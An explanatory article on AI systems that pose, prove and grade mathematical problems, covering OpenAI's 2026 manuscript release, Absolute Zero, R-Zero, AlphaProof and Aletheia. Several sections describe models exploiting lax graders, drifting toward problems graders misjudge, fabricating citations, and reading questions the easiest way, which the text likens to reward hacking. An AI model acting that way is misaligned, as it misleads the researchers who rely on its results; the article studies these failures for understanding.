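# Closed generate-and-grade loops in AI research: when a model writes the problem, the proof and the verdict before humans review

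## What a closed generate-and-grade loop is

A closed generate-and-grade loop is a pipeline in which an AI system poses a problem, solves it and judges the solution before any person reviews the result. In an invented example, a language model conjectures, without yet having a proof, that infinitely many prime numbers leave the remainder 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. The model then writes a proof. It assumes there are only finitely many such primes, multiplies them all together, multiplies the product by 4 and adds 1. The resulting number leaves the remainder 1 when divided by 4, and none of the primes on the list divides it. The model concludes that the number must have another prime factor of the same kind, so the list was incomplete. A second model reads the proof and marks it correct. A mathematician first sees the conjecture, the proof and the verdict the next morning, in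 a folder of accepted results.

She needs a few minutes to find the gap in the proof. If 5 were the only prime on the list, the recipe would give 4 × 5 + 1 = 21, which is 3 × 7, and both 3 and 7 leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Two primes of the wrong kind can multiply to a number of the right kind, so the proof doesn't justify the word "must". The statement is true, but textbooks already prove it by a different route, so the conjecture was not new either. Real systems already work roughly this way. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that some of them state a conjecture, prove it and check their own proof with very little human involvement.

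### Stages and roles

The loop has five stages: posing, solving, grading, selecting and human review. The proposer is the model, or the role played by a model, that chooses or writes the problem. The solver then produces a candidate, which is a solution that has not yet been accepted, and often produces several. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician describes the common "best-of-n" strategy, in which a model writes several solutions, grades them itself and submits the strongest. The grader is the automated part that accepts or rejects a candidate, such as a language model that reads the proof or a program that tests it. A developer can use the same model as proposer, solver and grader.

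Selection, in which someone decides which accepted results are worth showing, is easy to overlook because it happens after grading and looks like housekeeping. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. To tell how good the solver is, readers need to know how many problems and attempts were behind the successes. The mathematician Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". AGMAI, an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, has therefore asked laboratories in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated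 Mathematics* (2026) to report how they chose their problems and how many others of comparable difficulty the models failed to solve.

The grader's errors affect what reaches the human reviewer. A false accept is a wrong candidate that the grader passes, like the proof about primes above, and the false-accept rate is the share of wrong candidates that it passes. Graders also reject correct candidates, which loses a result but puts nothing false in front of the reviewer, and usually nobody notices. Both language models and programs make false accepts. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* is a collection of unsolved problems, each with a checking program. Epoch AI, the research organization behind it, warns that such a program may accept an answer that lacks the conceptual advance its designer wanted to detect.

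### Proofs, open problems and proof assistants

A research proof starts from statements other mathematicians already accept and reaches its claim by steps that each follow from what came before. Its authors write for specialists and leave out whatever a specialist can supply. Anyone checking the proof therefore has to reconstruct the missing steps, and a sentence that reads smoothly can still contain a gap. Mathematicians have dealt with this for centuries by agreeing on truth through consensus, as Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) puts it. That consensus has rested partly on a rule, stated by AGMAI, that a paper's authors should understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. A paper produced by a closed loop has no such author when it is accepted.

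A problem is open when nobody is known to have solved it, so a problem can be listed as open even though a solution has been published. OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he personally knows of no solution. GPT-5 had found published work that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. A proposer that labels its own problem "open" is making a claim about the literature, and somebody has to check that claim separately from the proof.

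Open problems also differ widely in how much effort they have resisted. Epoch AI asks the mathematicians who contribute to its collection how many people have seriously tried each problem, and the answers range from 2–4 to 50–100. It also asks how long the best-placed mathematician would need, working full time, for an even chance of success. Those guesses range from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, though the contributors stressed that they might be no better than noise. Whether an open problem is easy or famous, it has no answer key. The grader therefore has only the argument to judge, whereas on an Olympiad question it can compare the result with a known answer.

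A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A person or a model must first translate the statement and the proof from ordinary mathematical language, which is called formalization. The translation must spell out much of what human authors skip. For example, *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (2024) breaks 13 olympiad problems down into 1,330 lemmas, which are small intermediate statements. In the invented example, Lean would stop at the step that claims another prime "of the same kind", because no rule of logic yields it. Lean checks the proof of the formal statement it receives, but not whether that statement matches the one in the original problem or paper, which is called statement fidelity.

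### Degrees of closure

Developers can close a loop at some stages and leave it open at others. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician then at the University of California, Los Angeles, kept the loop open in late 2025 when he used ChatGPT to work on a question about a 1983 optimization method. He chose the question and checked each answer himself. ChatGPT kept returning incorrect proofs, but some parts were sound, and he fed those into the next prompt. Quanta Magazine reports that he had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and a proof of the full result a few days later. Because Ryu did the grading, a machine could not wrongly accept a proof and pass it on to others.

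The table lists five arrangements in which people do less of the work or do it later. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes First Proof, a February 2026 challenge for which 11 mathematicians took ten lemmas from papers they had written but not yet released. In self-play training, a model makes up exercises for itself and learns from its attempts.

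| Arrangement | Who poses | Who solves | Who grades | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An olympiad sat by a model (OpenAI, 2025) | The competition's human problem-setters | An experimental language model | Three former medalists | The same three people |
| First Proof | Eleven mathematicians, from their own unreleased work | Any entrant's model | Human experts | Human experts |
| Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems | Professional mathematicians | Any model | A program for each problem | The mathematician who contributed the problem, after a success |
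| Self-play training | A model | The same model or another | A program or a language model | Normally nobody, item by item |
| OpenAI's release of October 2026 | Unconfirmed | An unreleased model | Lean for many proofs; the announcement names no other grader | Mathematicians, mostly after publication |

Even the olympiad row is less open than it looks. The three medalists graded the final proofs independently and by the standards that apply to human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Any best-of-n selection would have happened before they saw the proofs. The olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said his organization could not validate the methods behind the AI results, including the amount of computation and any human involvement. Outsiders can see who graded the final version of a proof, but developers usually don't disclose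 how much automatic grading came before it.

Whether the release in the last row came from a closed loop in the strict sense depends on who posed the problems. The model worked on problems "which OpenAI posed to its agents", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, by the Czech broadcaster ČT24, says that OpenAI's team created new test sets of unsolved problems once the models had mastered olympiad questions. The prompt also suggests that the solver received its problem from elsewhere, since it instructed the model to resolve the problem even if it was "open", as quoted by the blogger thezvi (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*. A model may still have helped to draw up the list, and OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, does not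 say who chose the problems or how. For the best-known problems, the doubt is only about who chose them. The computer scientist Subhash Khot formulated the Unique Games Conjecture, for which the release contains a claimed proof, so a model could have chosen that problem but not worded it. The doubt matters more for obscure problems, where a proposer has room to pick or phrase a question that suits the solver.

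### Why developers automate the verdict

The most obvious reason is that few people can judge a research proof, and they take a long time to do it. When OpenAI published its answers to First Proof in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it acknowledged that correctness on such problems "is hard to establish without expert review". After the challenge's second round in June 2026, Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the models also produced large amounts of worthless text, which required "heroic interventions to sift sense from slop". Long proofs add to the reviewers' work. Many of the papers in OpenAI's October release run to over 100 pages, and the proof of a Yang-Mills theory result the company announced later that month had 1,147 pages and went to a committee of five physicists, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics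 does not add up*.

Training by reinforcement learning requires far more verdicts than this. The solver produces candidates, the grader gives each a number called the reward (in the simplest case 1 for "accepted" and 0 for "rejected"), and an algorithm adjusts the solver's internal parameters to make candidates like the rewarded ones more probable. The cycle then repeats. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer has 10,000 problems and the solver tries each one 16 times, producing 160,000 proofs. An expert who needs an hour per proof and works 2,000 hours a year would need 80 years to grade this single pass through the problems. In June 2025, Tao said of olympiad-level proofs, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those."

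Developers of formal systems found one way around the shortage early on. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) presented a theorem prover that had learned to solve high-school competition problems in Lean, including two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean can check a proof without an expert. Epoch AI took a different route for its open problems and accepts only those whose solutions a fairly simple program can check, such as a request for a polynomial with a certain rare property. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the aim is to evaluate AI systems at scale without having people read every proof. This narrows the choice of problems, which tend to be concrete and exclude the slower work of building a theory. Using language models as graders would remove that restriction, since they can read any proof in ordinary prose. Epoch AI considered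 their verdicts too unreliable for advanced material when it launched the collection, though the models it was then testing, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, are no longer the newest.

Automating the reward also changes what the solver learns. Let *c* be the share of its candidates that are correct, *a* the share of correct candidates that the grader accepts, and *f* the false-accept rate. The average reward is then

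*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *f*.

Training pushes this sum up. The solver may write more correct proofs, which raises *c*, or its wrong proofs may shift toward the kind that the grader tends to pass, which raises *f* even though the grader hasn't changed. The reward looks the same in both cases. A grader that compares only final answers allows the second case because it passes any wrong proof that ends in the correct answer. *Big-Math* (2025), a paper on a training dataset, cites findings by Wang and colleagues that reasoning models frequently reach the correct answer through incorrect steps.

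### Training data and published claims

Some closed loops produce training data and others produce claims for people to read, and a false accept does different damage in each. In training, one wrong verdict among 160,000 hardly matters. Random grading errors add noise and slow learning. If the errors share a pattern (for example, the grader always accepts a sentence that begins with "clearly"), the solver will learn to exploit it because doing so earns reward. The damage appears later, when the trained model argues badly in a particular way. A developer who finds the cause can't fix the model by deleting the faulty data, because that data has already changed the model's parameters, and may have to retrain from an earlier version.

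When claims are published, by contrast, each false accept is a separate wrong theorem that other people may cite and build on, which spreads the error to their work. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts one day after the October release, because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers. A published paper can also be found, corrected and withdrawn, but readers who had no part in running the loop do most of the work of finding errors.

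So a developer can reasonably accept a laxer grader for training than for publication, in exchange for more verdicts. Problems arise when output graded for one use is put to another. OpenAI's manuscripts came out of an internal evaluation of what the model could do, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In a test with 4,000 problems, 40 wrong verdicts change the score by at most one percentage point, but if all 40 were false accepts and the output were published, 40 false theorems would be in print.

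## How a model poses its own problems

In the hypothetical loop about prime numbers, the model made up its own conjecture. Developers can get problems from models in three other ways. A model can extract an open question from a published paper, vary a solved problem, or act as the proposer in self-play, where a solver tries each problem and the proposer's reward depends on how the attempts went. Many systems combine these methods. The methods differ in how much human judgment went into the problem and in what check, if any, shows that the problem makes sense.

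### Open questions from the literature

An extracted question has the advantage that a mathematician once thought it worth asking, but the model must also extract everything the question depends on. Suppose a mathematician limits the discussion to finite graphs in a paper's introduction, then asks on the last page whether "every graph" has some property. A model that copies only the last page poses a different question, perhaps one with an easy infinite counterexample. Catalogues of short, self-contained entries reduce this risk. One is the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public database in which contributors record number sequences and unproved observations about them. *OEIS Open* (2026) examines how many such conjectures language models can prove.

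A catalogue can still list a solved problem as open, as happened with the ten Erdős problems that GPT-5 was said to have solved in October 2025. Such a mistake may go unnoticed in a closed loop. The proposer copies the word "open" from a list, the solver reproduces an argument from its training data, and the grader correctly accepts the proof, although the result is not new. A developer can have a model search the literature before the solver starts, and the Erdős episode suggests that models are useful for this, since GPT-5 found papers that a specialist had missed. A search that finds nothing does not prove that the problem is open, because an earlier author may have proved the result under another name or as a special case of a theorem in a different field.

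### Variants and new conjectures

Varying a known theorem is the easiest way to get many problems that are at least related to real mathematics. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) trained the Self-play Theorem Prover to do this in Lean, and they print three of its conjectures next to the theorems they came from. One starting theorem was the inequality 1 + *x*² ≤ (1 + *x*)² for *x* between 0 and 1. The model generalized it to 1 + *x*ⁿ ≤ (1 + *x*)²ⁿ for every whole number *n* ≥ 1. This is harder, but it can be proved the same way, by expanding the power on the right and dropping the unneeded terms, none of which is negative.

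The other two examples are weaker mathematically. In one, the model started from the fact that *n* − 1 divides *n*ᵏ − 1 and derived the claim that dividing *x*ⁿ − 1 by *x* − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The remainder is always 0, so the new statement is weaker than the original. In the third example, the model took the sum of a particular geometric series and replaced one number with a variable *a* between 0 and 1. The formula holds for every real number *a*, so the restriction is unnecessary. Dong and Ma selected these examples by hand to show the quality of the output, so a typical conjecture may well be worse. The examples are still good enough to serve as exercises, which is what the system needed.

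Other systems propose statements without varying a particular theorem. In *LeanConjecturer*, Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025) used a language model to generate 12,289 conjectures from 40 files of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics formalized in Lean. They discarded those that Lean could not parse or that aesop, an automatic proof-search routine, could prove by itself. They call the remaining 3,776 (31 percent) valid and non-trivial. However, a statement can pass this filter just because it needs one well-chosen lemma that aesop does not find, and every false statement that Lean can parse will pass because it has no proof.

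*PatternMiner* (2026) presents a system that tries to refute its conjectures before attempting to prove them. An agent built on a language model trains a small model, such as a decision tree or a small neural network, on mathematical examples. It then examines what the small model relies on and turns that into a precise conjecture. The agent searches for counterexamples with mathematical software and uses any it finds to refine the conjecture and train the next small model. The system worked on problems mainly from algebraic combinatorics and proved conjectures related to four of them.

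A counterexample search takes little compute and catches many false conjectures, but a false conjecture can still pass it. For example, *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every integer *n* from 0 to 39, but at *n* = 40 it equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A program that stopped at 39 would let through the conjecture that the expression is always prime.

A formal language also limits what a model can propose. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) points out that proof assistants depend on libraries that people have largely built by hand, which makes truly novel conjectures difficult to verify. Stating a good conjecture sometimes requires a new definition, and a model that only combines what is already in the library won't produce one.

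### Absolute Zero: problems that a program can answer

In self-play, the difficulty of a problem matters more than its novelty. A solver learns nothing from a problem it always gets right or always gets wrong, because all its attempts receive the same reward. The developer therefore wants a proposer whose problems get harder as the solver improves.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model to both propose and solve small programming tasks. Each task is built from a program, an input and the output that the program returns. For example, the program might add up the digits of a number, with 347 as the input and 14 as the output. In one kind of task, the solver predicts the output from the program and the input. In another, it is given the program and the output and has to find any input that yields 14, such as 347 or 59. In the third, it sees several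 inputs and outputs and has to write the program.

In each round, the system shows the model some of its earlier tasks and prompts it to write a different one. The model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to obtain the correct answer, so the proposer cannot get it wrong. The system rejects programs that crash, return nothing or call certain risky packages. It also runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, because a task whose answer changes from run to run has no correct answer. This test is weak, since a program that returns a different value once in a hundred runs would still pass about 98 percent of the time.

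The solver then tries the task several times, and Python checks each answer. Let *s* be the share of attempts that succeed. The proposer's reward is

1 − *s* if *s* lies strictly between 0 and 1, and 0 if *s* is 0 or 1.

A success rate of 0.1 thus gives a reward of 0.9, a rate of 0.5 gives 0.5, and a rate of 0.9 gives 0.1. After computing both roles' rewards, the training algorithm updates the shared model and the next round begins.

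Zhao and colleagues explain that moderately difficult tasks receive the highest reward, but the formula gives a higher reward the less often the solver succeeds, as long as it succeeds at least once. The average reward is closer to their description, because the solver may fail every attempt at a hard task by chance. Suppose the solver makes ten attempts at each task and has a true probability *p* of succeeding on each attempt. A task with *p* = 0.1 then has a 35 percent chance of producing no successes, which gives the proposer no reward. The average reward over many tasks with the same *p* is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 0.55 at *p* = 0.1 and 0.50 at *p* = 0.5, and peaks at about 0.70 when *p* is near 0.23. With more attempts per task, the peak moves toward harder tasks.

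Training on the posed tasks raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on code. The proposer's reward contributed only a little. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the proposer without training it, the average for the base model in this comparison fell from 46.8 to 45.4. When they stopped showing it earlier tasks and used a fixed prompt, the average fell to 43.8. Keeping the problems varied seems to have mattered more than tuning their difficulty.

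### R-Zero: problems whose answers come from a vote

Most mathematical problems don't come with a program that computes the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one base model, called the Challenger and the Solver. The Challenger writes questions in ordinary mathematical prose, and the Solver supplies the answers. The two models are trained in turn, with one kept fixed while the other learns.

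The Challenger writes a question and the Solver answers it ten times. The most frequent answer becomes the label, which is the answer that the system will treat as correct. Let *p* now be the share of the ten answers that match this label. The Challenger's reward, before deductions, is

1 − 2 × |*p* − ½|.

It is highest when half of the answers agree with the label and falls off evenly on both sides.

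| Rate | Absolute Zero (rate = share of correct answers) | R-Zero (rate = share of answers that match the most frequent one) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The system then subtracts a penalty for repetition. It groups the questions in a batch by how much their wording overlaps, and the penalty for each question equals its group's share of the batch. A question in a group that makes up a quarter of the batch loses 0.25. Without this penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score fell from 49.07 to 45.76.

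Once the Challenger has trained, it writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps each question for which three to seven of the Solver's ten answers match the label. The Solver then trains on the questions that remain, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 otherwise. Then the cycle starts again.

The formula measures agreement, which is only loosely related to correctness. If five of the ten answers contain the same mistake and the other five are scattered, the mistaken answer becomes the label and the Challenger receives the full reward. An ambiguous question can also earn the full reward. For example, the number of ways five friends can sit at a round table is 24 if rotations count as the same arrangement, and 120 if the seats are numbered. If the Solver reads the question each way equally often, its answers split evenly and the Challenger receives 1.0 for a badly worded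 question. Huang and colleagues argue that their filter also removes ambiguous questions, because these tend to produce very low agreement. That is true when the answers scatter widely, but a question with two natural readings falls in the middle of the range that the filter keeps.

Huang and colleagues measured how often the labels were right. They took 200 questions from each of the first three iterations, which end at steps 15, 30 and 45 of the Solver's training. They compared the labels with GPT-4o's answers, which they assumed were always correct. In an appendix, they repeated the comparison with Google's Gemini as judge. They also tried a version in which a single model plays both roles.

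| Solver training step | Correct labels, GPT-4o as judge | Correct labels, Gemini as judge | Correct labels, one shared model | Mathematics score, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 63.4% | 48.06 |
| 30 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 46.6% | 48.44 |
| 45 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 32.6% | 49.12 |
| 60 | not reported | 42.2% | 33.8% | 46.52 |

The two judges differ by 8 to 14 points, so each figure is approximate, but both show a steep decline. The decline measured by GPT-4o is 16 points, while chance accounts for perhaps 7 points either way with 200 questions per sample. The questions had also become harder, since the Solver from step 15 scored 59 percent on the first set and 47 percent on the third. As problems get harder, the majority answer is wrong more often, and each wrong label rewards a mistake and penalizes the right answer.

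The Solver nevertheless improved from its starting score of 42.57 until step 45, when more than half of its labels were wrong by Gemini's count. A model can evidently learn something from very noisy labels. Its performance then fell. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels alone explain the decline, because a much smaller model began to get worse when about 71 percent of its labels were still correct. They suspect that models trained only on their own output lose variety and amplify their own biases. The shared model did worse at every step, which they attribute to overconfidence when the same model sets and solves the problems.

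Later work has kept the loop but changed what goes into it. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the Challenger human-written examples to imitate and trains the Solver on problems of medium difficulty from both human and machine sources. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that R-Zero's reward captures only how confused the solver is. The paper aims to teach a model to use tools on images, and a question can confuse the solver without giving it any reason to use a tool. A proposer's reward selects for whatever it measures, so rewarding only difficulty for the current solver can miss other qualities that make a problem worth posing.

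### Posing problems in a formal language

A developer who uses a proof assistant such as Lean doesn't need a vote to decide whether a posed statement is true. The statement is true if Lean accepts a proof of it and false if Lean accepts a proof of its negation. Some statements end up with neither proof because both were too hard for the solver to find.

Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof trained on problems that a language model had translated into the formal language Lean. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. People have formalized far too few problems to train such a system. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a version of Gemini therefore translated about 1 million problems, from middle school to olympiad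 level, into about 80 million Lean statements. With about 80 statements per problem, they can't all be faithful translations. This does little harm in training, because a mistranslation is still a problem, and Lean can check a proof of it just as well.

AlphaProof also poses problems while working on a hard one. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system generates millions of variants of the target problem and learns from them before it returns to the target. Some variants are simpler, some are more general and some are only loosely related to the original, according to *DeepMind’s latest*, and the system tries to prove or disprove each. A bad variant here only wastes computing time, because people chose the target and the system succeeds only when Lean accepts a proof of it.

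The Self-play Theorem Prover has no single target. Its proposer, called the conjecturer, receives a known theorem with its proof and one lemma from that proof, and writes a related statement. The prover makes 32 attempts to prove it, and Lean checks them. A conjecture enters the conjecturer's training data only if between one and eight attempts succeed (at most a quarter) and the successful proof uses the given lemma. In the table above, this rule would admit the problem with a success rate of 0.1 and reject the other two. Unlike R-Zero, the rule keeps false conjectures out of the conjecturer's training data, because it requires a proof that Lean has accepted.

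The system's own conjectures gave the prover far more to learn from than existing problems did. Dong and Ma had also collected statements from LeanWorkbook, a set of about 89,000 problems that others had translated into Lean. In an experiment with Isabelle, another proof assistant, the prover at one point wrote 2.5 million proofs for the LeanWorkbook statements it had not yet solved, and 131 of those proofs were correct, about one in 19,000. It proved at least 47 percent of the conjectures the system had posed. In the main experiment, with 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs, the system eventually proved 28.5 percent of LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2 percent for the best earlier method.

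Dong and Ma examined 20 of the unproved statements by hand and found that 13 were unprovable, in some cases because the original problem had left out an assumption. Since 16 of the 20 were accurate translations, at least nine of the 13 accurately translated a faulty problem. From this sample, Dong and Ma estimate that a perfect prover would score between 38.7 and 68.5 percent, so a low score on a collection like this partly reflects flaws in the problems.

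A conjecturer can also satisfy every check and still get stuck on a few topics. Dong and Ma expected that rewarding each conjecture separately would lead the model to repeat whichever type works best. They therefore give more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved LeanWorkbook statements, which keeps the mix of algebra, number theory and calculus close to the dataset's. They also discard the 20% of conjectures whose proofs are shortest relative to the length of the statement, since the model could otherwise make a statement look hard by making it complicated. *LeanConjecturer* lists a tendency to settle on particular topics among its system's remaining problems. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) analyzes when such a loop can enlarge the set of theorems that a prover can prove at all.

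### When the grader makes mistakes

Python and Lean rarely accept a wrong answer. If a developer keeps one of these reward formulas but grades with a language model instead, the proposer can get a higher reward for impossible problems than for good ones.

Suppose the grader accepts every correct proof and 10 percent of wrong ones. If the solver proves a true statement correctly in 10 percent of its attempts, the pass rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the proposer receives 0.81 under Absolute Zero's formula. If the statement is false, every proof of it is wrong and the grader passes 10 percent of them, so the proposer receives 0.90. With a perfect grader, the proposer would have received 0.90 for the true statement and nothing for the false one.

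With the same pass rates, a reward that peaks at a pass rate of one half does better here, giving the true statement 0.38 and the false one 0.20. But if the grader passes half of the wrong proofs that use some type of argument, the false statement gets the full 1.0 and the true one, with a pass rate of 0.55, gets 0.90. At a false-accept rate of 10 percent, the Self-play Theorem Prover's rule would have admitted both statements.

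Training makes rewarded problems more frequent, so the proposer drifts toward topics and phrasings where the grader misses errors, even if it has no representation of the grader's weaknesses. The solver doesn't counteract this drift, because both proposer and solver benefit when the grader wrongly accepts a proof of a hard problem. In a game such as Go, each player gains by exposing the other's errors, whereas the theoretical analysis of theorem-proving self-play describes the prover and conjecturer as cooperative.

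A developer can detect some of this by also having the solver try to prove the negation of each statement. If the grader accepts both a proof and a disproof of the same statement, at least one of the verdicts is wrong. The test doubles the computation, and it misses cases in which the grader accepts a faulty proof of one side and no proof of the other.

### Judging whether a problem is interesting

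A statement can be true, clear, unproved and hard, and still be uninteresting. A proposer can produce endless statements like this, such as by asking for the last digit of a huge, arbitrary sum. Proof checkers don't test whether a statement is interesting, and developers have tried several other ways to do so. *MECA* (2026) presents an agent for constructing conjectures that are both well specified and valuable, though it is much harder to check that a conjecture is valuable than that it is well specified.

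*Mapping Mathematical Hardness* scores machine-made conjectures by their distance from known ones. A model turns each conjecture into a list of numbers, so the known conjectures form a cloud of points. The score is a new conjecture's Mahalanobis distance from that cloud, which is its distance from the center, adjusted for how widely the points spread in each direction. In one dimension, this is the number of standard deviations from the average. The score can flag a near-copy of a known conjecture, but a large distance is harder to interpret, since a nonsensical statement may also lie far from the known ones. The score also doesn't show whether somebody has already proved the statement.

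*What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) notes that most current systems rely on a single stand-in for interest, such as the ratio of proof length to statement length, which the Self-play Theorem Prover also uses to discard contrived conjectures. The study compares such measures with what mathematicians select. Its main finding is that mathematicians largely agree on what is interesting, and that how they weigh things varies by individual author but not by subfield. This is encouraging for automation, because a developer would have nothing general to train a proposer on if taste varied completely from person to person.

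According to the same study, it is also unclear whether a language model asked to judge how interesting a theorem is evaluates the theorem or remembers that it became famous. Tests on well-known results can't separate the two, and a conjecture that a model has just written has no reputation to remember.

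## How solutions are produced and revised until a grader accepts

In the simplest loop, the solver writes one proof and the grader judges it once. Systems built for research mathematics usually send the grader's objections back to the solver and let it try again:

1. A person or a proposer fixes the problem statement and a budget, such as a number of rounds or hours.
2. The solver writes one or more candidates.
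3. The grader reads each candidate and returns a verdict with a list of objections.
4. If the grader accepts a candidate, the loop outputs it and stops.
5. If the budget has run out, the loop reports failure and stops.
6. Otherwise, the solver revises the candidate to meet the objections, and the loop returns to step 3. If the objections rule out the whole approach, it returns to step 2.

In the invented example about primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, the grader might object that 21 = 3 × 7 has no prime factor of the right kind. A good revision changes the construction by multiplying the listed primes together, doubling the product, squaring the result and adding 1. Every odd prime factor of a number that is 1 more than a square leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so the new number must have a prime factor of the right kind that isn't on the list. If 5 is the only prime on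 the list, the result is 10² + 1 = 101, which is a prime of the right kind. A bad revision keeps the faulty step and adds that it follows from "standard results on prime factors". Both revisions respond to the objection, so a grader that doesn't check the added sentence will accept either.

### Aletheia

Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia follows this cycle closely. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Generator that writes a solution, a Verifier that examines it and a Reviser that repairs it. They continue until the Verifier approves a solution or they reach a preset limit on attempts. All three run on Gemini models and work in ordinary mathematical prose, without a proof assistant.

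Feng and colleagues observed that a model can often find errors in a proof it has just written, provided the Verifier sees the finished solution without the reasoning that led to it. As possible explanations, they suggest that training may encourage models to guess or bluff when they have to produce an answer, and that a long chain of reasoning toward a wrong conclusion may make that conclusion more probable to the model. In either case, withholding the reasoning only removes the effect of the earlier text. If the model treats a false lemma as true, the Generator will use it and the Verifier will probably accept it.

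Before building the loop, Feng and colleagues measured how much additional compute alone improved accuracy. They ran Gemini Deep Think, a system that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, once per problem at each level of compute, without tools, and human experts graded the results. On 30 olympiad-level proof problems, accuracy rose substantially as compute grew by orders of magnitude, then leveled off. A version from January 2026 needed about a hundredth of the compute to match the version from July 2025. More compute also helped on FutureMath Basic, an internal set of PhD-level exercises, but accuracy stayed much lower. Mathematicians who tried the model found that its mistakes and fabrications made it less useful for the longer arguments that research requires. Feng and colleagues concluded that more compute would not be enough by itself.

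With the loop added, the system scored 95.1 percent on the olympiad-level set and beat Deep Think at every compute level tested with the same base model. The team also gave Deep Think the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly. Deep Think solved eight of them, using about twice as much compute per problem. This second comparison favors Aletheia because it excludes any problems that Deep Think could solve and Aletheia couldn't.

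Aletheia can also report that it has failed. It returned solutions to 29 of the 30 olympiad-level problems, with an accuracy of 98.3 percent on those 29. On FutureMath Basic it answered fewer than 60 percent of the exercises, and more than 82 percent of its answers were correct. At exactly 60 and 82 percent, 100 exercises would yield about 40 admissions of failure, 49 correct solutions and 11 wrong ones that look just like the correct ones. Feng and colleagues found that the admissions of failure made their work with mathematicians more efficient, since nobody had to read doubtful proofs of those problems.

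The agent can also search the web and run Python code. Without search, the model invented sources. One proof about a knot relied on Theorem 3.1 of a nonexistent paper, for which the model gave a journal, volume and page numbers. Internet access alone didn't fix the problem, but extensive training in using search greatly reduced it. The remaining errors are harder to spot. In one case, the model cited a real 1976 paper by Galambos for a "classical result" on prime factors that the paper doesn't contain. A grader that only checks whether a reference exists would accept that citation. Python made little difference, probably because the model already calculated well.

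Aletheia also tends to interpret an ambiguous question in the way that is easiest to answer. In the team's evaluation on open Erdős problems, 50 of its 63 technically correct solutions missed what Erdős meant. Feng and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the intended task.

### A pipeline that demands citations

A much smaller team can build a similar loop from commercial models. In *Can a Lightweight Automated AI Pipeline Solve Research-Level Mathematical Problems?*, Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro and adapted a solve-and-verify program that Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had written for olympiad problems. They rewrote the prompts for university-level and research mathematics, and required the model to give a specific reference for every non-trivial claim and explain what the reference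 contributes.

The citation rule makes a proof easier to check, because a reader can look up a named theorem instead of reconstructing it. In a test on exercises from a category theory textbook, the pipeline cited the correct sections of the book. But the Galambos example shows that a real reference can fail to support the claim, so the rule only works if the grader or a person opens the source.

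The pipeline solved all 12 problems in two sets from the International Congress of Chinese Mathematicians, comparable in difficulty to a university contest, and the team verified the proofs. It failed on famous conjectures in a third set. It then reported solving all ten unpublished questions in First Proof. Generating the ten solutions took minutes, but checking Problem 4, the only one the team fully verified, took hours. Meng and colleagues argued that the others were probably correct too, because the pipeline had reported failure on the famous conjectures. This is weak evidence because a model can recognize a famous conjecture as unsolved, whereas the First Proof questions were new to it.

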